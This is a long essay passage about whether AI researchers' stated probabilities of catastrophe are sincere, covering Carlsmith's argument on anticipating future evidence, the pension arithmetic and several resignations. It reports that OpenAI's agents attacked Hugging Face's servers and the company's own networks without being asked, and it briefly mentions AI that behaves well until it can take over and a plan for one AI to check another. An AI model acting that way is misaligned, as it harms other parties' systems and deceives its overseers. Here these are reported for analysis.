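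That need not be inconsistent, because they may think that AI will arrive anyway and that their own company will handle it more carefully. In an interview, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI when Anthropic has compared it to nuclear weapons, which the law doesn't let them build. By Thompson's account, Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. This is a reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't explain why someone who is deeply afraid of it should help to build it.

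Amodei's change of mind in 2026 is easier to date, but it came after new evidence. If the attack on Hugging Face both frightened him and persuaded him that the industry should slow down, his fear may have had no separate effect on what he did. His company, Anthropic, has also promised only one of the three steps he proposes, which is to give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depend on other people.

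Meanwhile, the companies kept raising money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share sale. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had raised $20 billion, responded to the essay with "Dario is right." He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

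Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing the July letter, because Anthropic's chief executive signed it and both companies welcomed its aims. People who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it had more to lose.

### A new religion?

The chants, the effigy and the talk of a rapture are easy to criticize. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, likens talk about AGI to talk about the Second Coming, or about the UFO that members of the Heaven's Gate cult expected to collect them. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion interviewed for the article, sees "forms of magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) highlights this remark. An essay published by Just Tech goes further, treating warnings about AI as old stories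 of the apocalypse in a new form. It concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Van Leeuwen's account of religious credence seems to fit the holiday party fairly well, because people were affirming a belief together in a special setting. A group that chants about the arrival of AGI may also become surer of it than the evidence warrants, and a member who has doubts may keep them to herself.

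But a forecast's resemblance to religion doesn't show whether it is true. People also described nuclear war in apocalyptic language, and nuclear weapons were a real danger. The people who chanted in 2022 expected AI to improve very quickly, and it has. In his comment on the July letter, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI says that within four years AI has gone from giving people their first experience of a machine that understood language to making breakthroughs in mathematics. This progress supports the expectation of powerful AI, but it gives much less support to the hope of a rapture or the fear of extinction.

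Amodei's essay also fits the comparison poorly. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and that events in 2026 changed his mind. Van Leeuwen would expect a factual belief to respond to evidence in this way. But this is Amodei's own account of his reasoning, and people rarely describe their beliefs as resistant to evidence.

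### Or a sales pitch?

Other critics think the language serves the companies' interests. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies needed something to sell after the boom began, and used a story about an immensely powerful technology to sell it. The institute itself adds that the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Quartz thought Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

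Clark's speech met the same suspicion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz called the speech sincere. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing an earlier interview with Clark, said he tends to ignore claims like Clark's from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy. But he takes Clark more seriously than most because of the quality of Clark's newsletter.

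Marketing explains the expectation and excitement inside AI companies better than it explains the fear. Investors and customers want to hear that a company will soon have something extraordinary, but it is less clear that they want to hear it may kill them. Companies do not always encourage even the excitement. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman told people online to expect less when rumours spread in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. He may just have wanted to avoid disappointing them later, but a company that cared only about hype could have let the rumours continue.

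Marketing also explains public statements better than private ones. Sutskever talked about the bunker to his own staff, and the public learned of it only because people who were there later told a reporter. He had nothing to sell his staff, although a leader may exaggerate to motivate a team. A person can mean what she says and still profit from it. An Anthropic employee who owns shares, for example, may be frightened by the same forecast that makes them valuable.

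## When the danger starts to feel real

Several well-known AI researchers became frightened of their own field within a few months of each other, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. A new model may give someone evidence she didn't have before, in which case she ought to change her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Or it may make a danger she already believed in feel real, which is what people usually mean when they say that something has sunk in. If the danger has only sunk in, she has learned nothing new and seems to have no reason to raise her estimate.

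### Three scientists in 2023

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of machines more capable than people. He understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for the world and that existential risk would matter only in a distant future.

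At the time he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was then better at reasoning. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

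Time reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT. The change sounds slower in his own account, where he first looked for mistakes and his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. In both accounts, he needed months to adjust. He also complains about a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he says he never used. Press reports of what researchers feel are therefore not always reliable.

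Bengio clearly had reason to change his credence. If human-level AI may arrive in ten years rather than two hundred, a catastrophe in the next twenty years is far more likely, whatever anyone feels about it. But the new forecast may also have made the danger easier to picture. Bengio writes that he often thinks of his grandchild, who was 20 months old. If human-level AI were centuries away, nobody he loved would live to see it, but on his new forecast it would probably arrive by the time the boy was in his early twenties. Some days, Bengio says, he wishes he could brush the thoughts away. New evidence about when a danger might come can help it sink in, because people can then work out who would be there.

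Hinton's forecast moved in the same direction. In an interview transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he says he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thinks it may take 20 years or less. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls thinking that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer. The two accounts of his earlier view don't quite match, and people often remember their old opinions only roughly, which makes it hard to tell later how much a new model changed their minds.

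In the first of these interviews, Hinton was asked whether he was concerned that a much smarter system could be dangerous, and he said "I do a bit." Fortune (2023) reported that when he left Google in May 2023, he told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. That week he told the interviewer for The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months. Either his fear had grown quickly or "a bit" was an understatement.

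Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, writes that Hinton had an "epiphany" when GPT-4 came out. Hinton had reasons for his new view, though the word suggests a sudden feeling. A person's knowledge depends on one particular brain and dies with it, so people can pass it on only slowly, by teaching. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and then share everything they have learned. Hinton concluded that digital systems would eventually become better than biological minds at acquiring knowledge. Beliefs based on evidence can also change suddenly, so the speed of the change doesn't show that only his feelings changed.

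Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, began thinking about minds and computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He accepted that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but he didn't worry because he thought it would take hundreds of years. In a June 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he describes the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He says he thinks about AI practically all the time and that it depresses him more than anything has for a very long time.

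Hofstadter does not claim to know that AI will destroy humanity, though he finds it conceivable. He is at least as upset that machines may leave people far behind, which makes him feel inferior. On timing, part of him says 5 years, part says 20, and part has no idea. He is intensely afraid without having an estimate, unlike the 30 percent researcher, who feels little fear despite having a precise one. According to the introduction to the excerpts, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so his fear can't have started with ChatGPT.

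### Surprised by what he expected

Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter all saw AI do things they hadn't expected it to do so soon. Carlsmith's experience is stranger, because he had expected language models to get better fast. He knew about scaling laws, the predictable improvement in models as developers train them with more data and computing power. Yet he writes that when he first tried one of the new models, his gut reacted as if to a "fire alarm".

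He gives some smaller examples. Although he had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, he had never pictured people simply talking to an intelligent machine until one answered him in a very human voice. Another time, a friend remarked that intelligent programs would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. Months later he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated environment like the computer game The Sims, where they hosted a Valentine's Day party. At a gut level, he then took more seriously the idea that he himself lives in a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such an environment, so he learned almost nothing new from the paper.

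Carlsmith also had a nightmare in which a company unveiled an AI that instantly wrote each person in the audience a message no familiar intelligence could have written. He read his message and thought, "it's just like they said," presumably referring to the people who worry about AI, a group he had belonged to for years.

Carlsmith calls recognising this kind of experience "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he takes from his acquaintance Trevor Levin. When something surprises us, we usually conclude that we were missing information. Carlsmith already had the information but had not put it together at a gut level. He compares this to a patient who has always known that she will die but still learns something when a doctor shows her the scans. The comparison is imperfect because the scans also give her new information about roughly when she will die.

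### Shock and alarm in 2026

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) describes a more recent shock. Shumer runs a company that makes AI writing tools, and his essay spread widely in February. He says he now tells an AI what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished work that is better than his own. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the AI and making corrections.

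Shumer likens the experience to realising that water has been rising around you "and is now at your chest". In this image there is new evidence, because the water has risen, but the person notices it late and all at once. He also says that he had been giving friends and family a "polite, cocktail-party version" of his views because the honest version sounded mad, so for a time he was saying less than he believed.

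Shumer's essay is about jobs rather than extinction, and he wants readers to respond with curiosity and urgency, not fear. *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) agrees with him that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but calls his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. People can accept much the same facts about what a model can do without sharing the alarm.

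OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed many more people. Willison (2026) called the story "wild" in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that the attack was clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. In the same report, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said that a related incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own networks, was probably "the most alarming event in this whole episode".

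None of the three says he became afraid. Nor does Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, although his company was attacked. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*, he calls the attack a "wake-up call" for an industry in which many companies haven't yet realised how much the threat has changed. These reactions resemble Hinton's reasons more than his sleepless nights.

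The attack was also stronger evidence for some people than for others. Someone who thought AI agents would never break into another company's servers without being asked had a lot to reconsider. Hobbhahn had presumably given an attack like this a fair chance, so it should have changed his estimate less. Carlsmith makes this idea precise in his main argument.

### Why today's estimate should include tomorrow's evidence

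Carlsmith noticed that many people become more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model. That is reasonable if they didn't expect the improvement. But people who already expect the next model to be much better, and know that seeing it will raise their estimate of the danger, should apparently raise that estimate now.

People can still sometimes predict which way their credence will move. Suppose a woman is 99 percent sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper. She should expect to become more confident. There is a 99 percent chance that her credence will rise by 1 point and a 1 percent chance that it will fall by 99, and these cancel out. The rule is that her credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have after reading it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

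Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which did not exist when he was writing. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will be "scary smart", whatever she means by that. If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Her credence today should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

If the model then turns out to be scary smart, her estimate should rise from 42 to 50 percent. Even evidence she expected can raise her estimate a little, because she wasn't certain of getting it.

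Now suppose she imagines the scary model from a distance and feels little. She guesses that seeing it would raise her credence to only 20 percent, so her credence today is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. But when she meets it, she has a gut reaction and says 50 percent. She could lose money as a result. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe, and asks readers to assume that someone could collect. Today she agrees to sell the ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, so she thinks she is making $10. When the time comes, she values it at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

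With two more steps, she loses money whatever happens. At the start, the buyer also makes a small side bet with her on the model. He pays her 50 cents if it is scary smart, and she pays him $2 if it isn't, which is fair if the chance that it is scary smart is 80 percent. Then, once she has seen the model, he offers to sell the ticket back to her for $45, which looks like a bargain.

| | GPT-6 is scary smart | GPT-6 is not scary smart |
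|---|---|---|
| She sells the ticket | +$30.00 | No sale |
| She buys it back | −$45.00 | No purchase |
| Side bet | +$0.50 | −$2.00 |
| **Total** | **−$14.50** | **−$2.00** |

She approved of every trade when she made it, but she has lost money before anyone knows whether there will be a catastrophe. In practice, few people will meet a buyer who can predict their reactions so well, but her inconsistency can harm her in other ways. Carlsmith suggests that she might regret what she posted online, or how little she did to make AI safe.

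The bet shows that her estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to adopt that estimate at home. The rule applies only if she expects her later credence to be a reasonable response to what she has seen. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will know more, but that doesn't settle whether he should trust a gut reaction driven by fear.

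The same arithmetic applies to the researcher who put the chance of extinction at 30 percent. Suppose that before she tried the new model, she thought there was an 80 percent chance it would be as good as it was, and that her estimate would be 35 percent if so and 10 percent if not. Her estimate at that point was 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30, and trying the model should have raised it to 35 percent. If she still said 30 the next morning, either she had been sure of what she would see or she didn't think it made extinction more likely. If her estimate did rise to 35, a change of 5 points is hardly enough to explain her tears.

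### How far worry can be expected to rise

The same rule limits the probability a person should give to a large rise in her credence. Suppose her present credence is *p*, and she thinks there is a chance *q* that it will one day be at least *x* times as large. That possibility alone contributes at least *q* × *x* × *p* to her average future credence, which has to equal *p*. So *q* can be at most 1/*x*. She should never think it more than 50 percent likely that her credence will double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold.

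This is demanding for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think the chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2 percent is at most one in ten thousand. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk this way makes good sense. Carlsmith suspects that they disagree more about the method than about the number.

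Other sceptics say they will take the danger seriously once the argument for it appears in a leading scientific journal. If they think there is a 10 percent chance of that within a few years, and that it would raise their credence to 1 percent, then their credence should already be at least 0.1 percent.

The limit applies to pessimists too. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 percent leaves a 0.1 percent chance that things turn out well. He should therefore think it at most 10 percent likely that his estimate will ever fall to 99 percent or lower, since that would make the chance of a good outcome at least ten times as large.

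Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would have built sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65 percent. If a catastrophe requires such systems, his figures implied that once the systems existed he would put the danger at 0.05/0.65, or about 8 percent. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "More than 8% scared." If he expected to say 20 percent at that point, for example, he should already have been saying 65 percent of that, or 13 percent. He soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

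By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a large rise was less than 50 percent likely. He considers whether he had received enough bad news since then to justify it, and decides he may simply have been wrong. In that case, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the better number. A sceptic who suddenly finds a 20 percent chance plausible should not settle for a lower one just to look consistent.

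Carlsmith also warns against taking spoken numbers too literally. If you press someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato, they might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times larger, but they have learned nothing new. They never had a precise credence. Estimates of AI risk should be taken more seriously than that, but they also vary. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others he can hardly remember why the argument seemed convincing. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days.

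### Waterfalls

A person can sometimes rationally expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace in which you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill you. If there isn't, you will pass a sign after one mile that says so. Your credence in dying is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. You also think there is an 80 percent chance that you will see no sign at one mile, which would raise your credence to 10 percent.

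This is coherent because the likely small rise in your credence balances the unlikely larger fall, from 8 percent to zero, if the sign appears. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in a similar position. She should expect to become more worried as the years pass without progress stalling, and then to relax again if the AI arrives and does no harm.

The waterfall justifies only a limited rise, though. Suppose the 30 percent researcher thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist within ten years, and a 40 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it existed. As she becomes certain that it will exist, her estimate should rise from 30 to 40 percent. If it rises to 70, either she has learned something else, perhaps that a promising safety method has failed, or one of her original estimates was wrong.

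The example also assumes that nobody can tell how big the waterfall is until it is too close to avoid. Some people who worry about AI think its danger is similarly hidden, because a system might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Carlsmith accepts that some warning signs may never appear, but he expects to see others. He objects when people count every bad sign as evidence for their view but refuse to count the absence of bad signs against it.

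### A rise in fear alone

Carlsmith sometimes writes as if the argument applied to fear as well as to credence. He says that people who get this right will, on average, be "just as scared as we are now" when they meet the next model. His mathematics doesn't support that claim, because it concerns only probabilities.

A woman who has a dental procedure on Friday might be 90 percent sure on Monday that it will hurt. On Friday morning she might still be 90 percent sure, but far more frightened. She could have predicted the increase in fear, since fear usually grows as a threat gets closer. Her estimates are consistent, and she has no reason to be terrified on Monday just because she will be on Friday.

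Her fear could still cost her money. On Monday she might accept £30 to give up a guaranteed stronger anaesthetic, and on Friday pay £190 to get it back. She would lose £160 because she had come to value relief more, not because her credence had changed. Likewise, if the researcher who estimated 30 percent was right to keep that estimate on the evening she wept, she broke no rule.

When a danger sinks in, people can learn something besides how likely it is. Carlsmith says he would trust a journalist to get the number of casualties in a war right, but a soldier to know what a casualty means. He also recalls the end of the film *Schindler's List*, in which Oskar Schindler, who has saved more than 1,100 people from the Holocaust, breaks down because selling his car could have saved ten more. Schindler already knew about the killing and had been paying for people's lives, but he came to feel differently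 about the car.

If the researcher learned something like this when she cried, she may be right to work harder afterwards, even though her estimate hasn't changed. She might also wish she had learned it sooner. Carlsmith thinks people can sometimes learn such things earlier by imagining what they will feel later, though he warns that making a catastrophe vivid doesn't help everyone.

### Getting used to it

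For other people, the danger never starts to feel real, or the feeling comes and then fades. Sutskever opened his November 2025 interview with Patel by saying how crazy it was that "all of this is real". Patel replied that it was also crazy how normal the "slow takeoff" felt, meaning the gradual arrival of very powerful AI. He would have expected spending roughly 1 percent of GDP on AI to feel like a bigger deal.

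Sutskever answered that people get used to things quickly, and that the change was still abstract because all anyone saw was news of some company announcing an enormous sum. Patel expected the average person to notice little difference even if AI progress became explosive. Sutskever disagreed because he thought AI would spread through the economy and people would feel its effects very strongly. They were discussing progress and money rather than catastrophe, but both of Sutskever's explanations could also apply to fear.

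Carlsmith also suggests that when people imagine a frightening future AI, they may imagine a strange world around it. Then a machine passes a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, and they are still sitting in the same apartment. It feels as if this can't be the frightening thing they had in mind. Sometimes they are right to relax. Beating people at chess, for example, turned out to show less about a machine's intelligence than they had assumed.

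Hinton's fear may have faded since 2023, when he said he couldn't sleep, though his forecast gave him no reason to be calmer. In the April 2025 television interview in which he compared AI to a tiger cub, he said he didn't despair, but mainly because "even I find it very hard to take it seriously", according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. By then AI had advanced faster than he had expected, and he thought there was a good chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years.

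Two remarks made two years apart are weak evidence of a trend, and a person can be afraid without despairing. Hinton also mentioned that he had spread his savings across several banks in case of cyberattacks using AI. He evidently takes that danger seriously, perhaps because he can picture an empty account and do something to prevent it.

People whose fear fades should not lower their estimate unless they have had good news. Suppose the 30 percent researcher knows that any model seems harmless to her after a year of daily use, and that she will then say 20 percent without having learned anything reassuring. She would buy Carlsmith's ticket for $29 today and sell it for $21 next year, losing $8. She could avoid the loss by keeping her estimate at 30 percent even after the model came to seem harmless.

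## Does calm show that a stated probability is insincere?

Many people who hear someone calmly give a high p(doom) conclude that she doesn't mean it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who really believed that AI might soon kill everyone would be visibly afraid or would live very differently.
2. The people who say they believe it are not visibly afraid and live as they always have.
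3. Therefore, they don't really believe it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The argument fails as a claim about everyone with a high p(doom), because Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months and Meindertsma cried every few days. It is more plausible as a claim about particular people, such as the 30 percent researcher, who sleeps well and pays into a pension.

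The writer Matt Ball makes this argument in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (March 2026). "None of the AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives," he says, and he compares them to people who say they expect to go to heaven. Ball has had moments of extraordinary ecstasy, and he says that if he truly believed he would feel like that all the time after he died, he would yearn for death. Religious people generally don't, so he doubts that they believe it either.

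The comparison is unfair to people who fear AI. Someone sure of heaven expects to gain by dying, but someone who gives extinction a 30 percent chance thinks she will probably be alive in ten years and still have rent to pay. "None" is also too strong, since several people have left well-paid jobs at AI companies over the danger. One resigned six months after Ball's post, and many people didn't believe him either.

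### A resignation that many people doubted

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the disbelief that met Coxon's post in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Some people thought the post was part of a campaign for regulation, or self-promotion, or an attempt to raise the value of AI companies. Others thought nobody could believe such a thing and respond by posting on Twitter. Only the second group was arguing from how believers behave, since the motives for lying that the first group suggested would exist whether AI researchers were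 calm or terrified.

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, suggested such a motive for the executives who called for a slowdown that month. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.*, he argued that slowing down would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source competitors. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings are terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause AI development just when the companies need to grow. It adds that whistleblowers can benefit from speaking out, since they may get podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group.

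Goedecke answers the sceptics by pointing out that Yudkowsky was already warning in print by 2008 that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and that others wrote about the idea even earlier, when nobody had an AI product to sell. Goedecke himself finds the danger "too silly to credit", so he is not defending his own side. The history is strong evidence that the early writers meant what they said, but weaker evidence about someone who joined an AI company in 2024, when worrying about extinction was already common there and the shares were valuable.

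Coxon's own case is better evidence in one way, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees' shares don't start to vest until six. With Anthropic reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, he may have given up a lot of money. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still had shares in OpenAI.

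However, giving up his shares can show only that Coxon himself was sincere, and his most disputed claim was about what other people believe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus rejects the forecast but thinks Coxon is in a position to say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly believe. Two of Coxon's former colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, also backed him up. Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

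### Would a believer look frightened?

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) assumes that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince people of it. He blames their manner. He writes that Hubinger announced his estimate as if it were "a fun little factoid". Wennerberg says he would be frantic if he thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance of human extinction next year, and he thinks most people would be too.

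He is imagining a much larger risk than Hubinger described, since a 10 percent chance within a decade is about 1 percent a year. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, put the chance of disaster within a year at about 20 percent. But he counted as a disaster anything that would stop people "going about life normally", including enslavement and major wars.

We can also check whether belief brings visible fear by looking at people who face more familiar dangers. A man in his early seventies has roughly a 30 percent chance of dying within ten years. If he plays bowls and books a holiday for next summer, nobody concludes that he disbelieves the risk. The comparison is imperfect, though, because he has had decades to get used to the idea of dying and expects his grandchildren to outlive him.

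Patients with a few months to live have less time to get used to their prognosis. Some are terrified, as Ivan Ilych was, while others joke with their visitors and worry about everyday things like parking. A nurse who wanted to know whether a cheerful patient had understood his prognosis would ask him about it, and might notice whether he had made a will, but she wouldn't conclude from his jokes that he hadn't understood.

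Soldiers and emergency workers often have to be calm to do their jobs. A firefighter who walks steadily into a burning house and keeps checking her air supply plainly believes the fire is dangerous. But she has trained for fires, has been in several, and will be out of danger by the evening, whereas nobody has practice at facing extinction.

These examples show that people can be calm about a danger they believe in, but not how often they are. Calm is good evidence of insincerity only if it is much rarer among sincere people than among insincere ones. Suppose that eight of every ten people who say 30 percent mean it, and that half of those eight seem calm, along with both of the people who don't mean it. Then four of the six calm people are sincere. Seeing that someone is calm should then lower our confidence that she is sincere from 80 percent to about 67 percent, so she is still more likely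 than not to mean what she says.

Wennerberg finds the activists of the protest group Stop AI easier to believe. Some have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to join the campaign. He says nobody would accuse them of not believing in the apocalypse, though one might accuse them of being mad. Believers can therefore avoid seeming insincere only by living in a way that makes them seem unhinged.

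### Deciding to stay calm

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about AI than almost anyone, and journalists sometimes ask how he copes with the end of the world. He gave three reasons for his calm in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025).

The first is a distaste for drama. As a writer, he thinks going mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he doesn't want to be a clichéd character. He also tries to remember that the end of the world is "not about me". Dwelling on his own feelings would mean thinking about something that matters much less to him than the disaster.

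Yudkowsky's third reason is that he decides to stay sane. He thinks people often do dramatic things under stress partly because they expect to, so he refuses to imagine himself breaking down. He compares this to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed, picturing himself getting up and letting his body follow. He treats the picture as a plan, even though it feels like a prediction. He insists this isn't lying to himself about what is likely to happen, and he doubts that many other people could do it.

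If he is right about himself, his calm is very weak evidence of whether he believes in the danger. He traces his distaste for drama to about age nine, when he decided not to become like a tormented wizard in a series of fantasy novels. He would presumably be calm about AI whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 99 percent. But people often misjudge why they feel as they do, and we have only his word for how his mind works.

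Several readers challenged Yudkowsky in the comments. One objected that staying sane means responding sensibly to new information as well as not making a fuss. Yudkowsky is scornful of journalists who ask how he copes, but this reader suggested that one of them might have been offering him a chance to influence the public debate. On this view, contempt can keep a person calm by shutting out unwelcome information.

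The objection is serious, but it doesn't support the charge of insincerity. Someone who avoids engaging with challenges to a belief may still hold it sincerely. The danger is that he will keep a probability he should have revised, up or down, or stick to a plan that no longer makes sense.

Another reader argued that people don't usually go mad when they expect a disaster, even a very likely one, although he said he hadn't researched this. A third said he was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". He had trouble sleeping when he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, before bed. His girlfriend suggested that the book might be the cause, and once he stopped reading it at night, he slept well again. He was still worried about extinction, so his sleep seems to have depended more on his bedtime reading than on his beliefs.

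### Changing jobs

People's actions may be a better guide to their beliefs than how calm they look. Wennerberg finds it revealing that Hubinger came to terms with a possible apocalypse by working on safety at a major AI company. Goedecke explains why a sincere believer might do that. Many AI researchers think that an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and many think that whoever first builds a superhuman AI will be able to stop everyone else from building one. If so, it matters a great deal who builds it first.

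A believer could reasonably leave, as Coxon did, or stay, as Hubinger did, so a person's choice of employer is weak evidence of sincerity. Coxon's shares are better evidence, because he probably wouldn't have left two months early if he didn't mean what he said.

A person can believe in a terrible danger and still think it wrong to hurt people, so sincere belief need not lead to violence, although some sceptics also argue that it would. Violence would not help either, since, as Goedecke points out, nobody could destroy every data centre in the world.

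### What a pension is worth

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks why anyone should invest in a pension if there is a more than 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by the next World Cup. The figure seems to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's estimate, which was for a decade. The answer depends on the size of the risk. If the danger lasts ten years and a saver retires after that, her pension loses value in proportion to the chance that she won't live to collect it.

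| Chance of extinction within ten years | If spread evenly, chance per year | Value to her of £100 in her pension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | £90 |
| 30% | 3.5% | £70 |
| 50% | 6.7% | £50 |
| 95% | 25.9% | £5 |

With a 30 percent chance of extinction, a pension is still a reasonable way to save. Many employers add to what their staff pay in. If the researcher's employer doubles her £100, the resulting £200 is worth £140 to her after allowing for that risk. At 95 percent it would be worth £10, and she would be better off spending the £100 now.

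Investment growth can also make up for the smaller risk. If she will retire in thirty years, her savings would have to grow by an extra 1.2 percent a year to offset a 30 percent chance of extinction, which is about what an expensive fund charges in fees. To offset a 95 percent chance, they would have to grow by an extra 10.5 percent a year, and hardly any investment does that for thirty years. Saving for retirement is therefore much what we would expect from someone who says 30 percent, but it needs an explanation if she says 95 percent.

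The answer also depends on what happens after the ten years. If the danger continued at 3.5 percent a year until she retired, £100 would be worth only £34 to her. She might also expect AI to make everyone so rich that nobody needs a pension. Or she might expect it to take her job, and then she would need her savings more.

Some people who worry about AI do save less. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace (2023) that he was not paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account. He thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted to be able to get to his money if there was a war or another disaster involving AI. He didn't say that he expected to be dead.

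A more direct case comes from a memoir by a Londoner who gradually became worried about AI. At a party in the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher cheerfully explained a plan to use a small, trustworthy AI to check a much more powerful one, which he compared to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. Later he mentioned that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. He didn't seem worried, but he and his colleagues were giving up a government incentive to save because of their beliefs. This is the opposite of what the sceptics would expect, though the story is only modest evidence because it is second-hand and told from memory.

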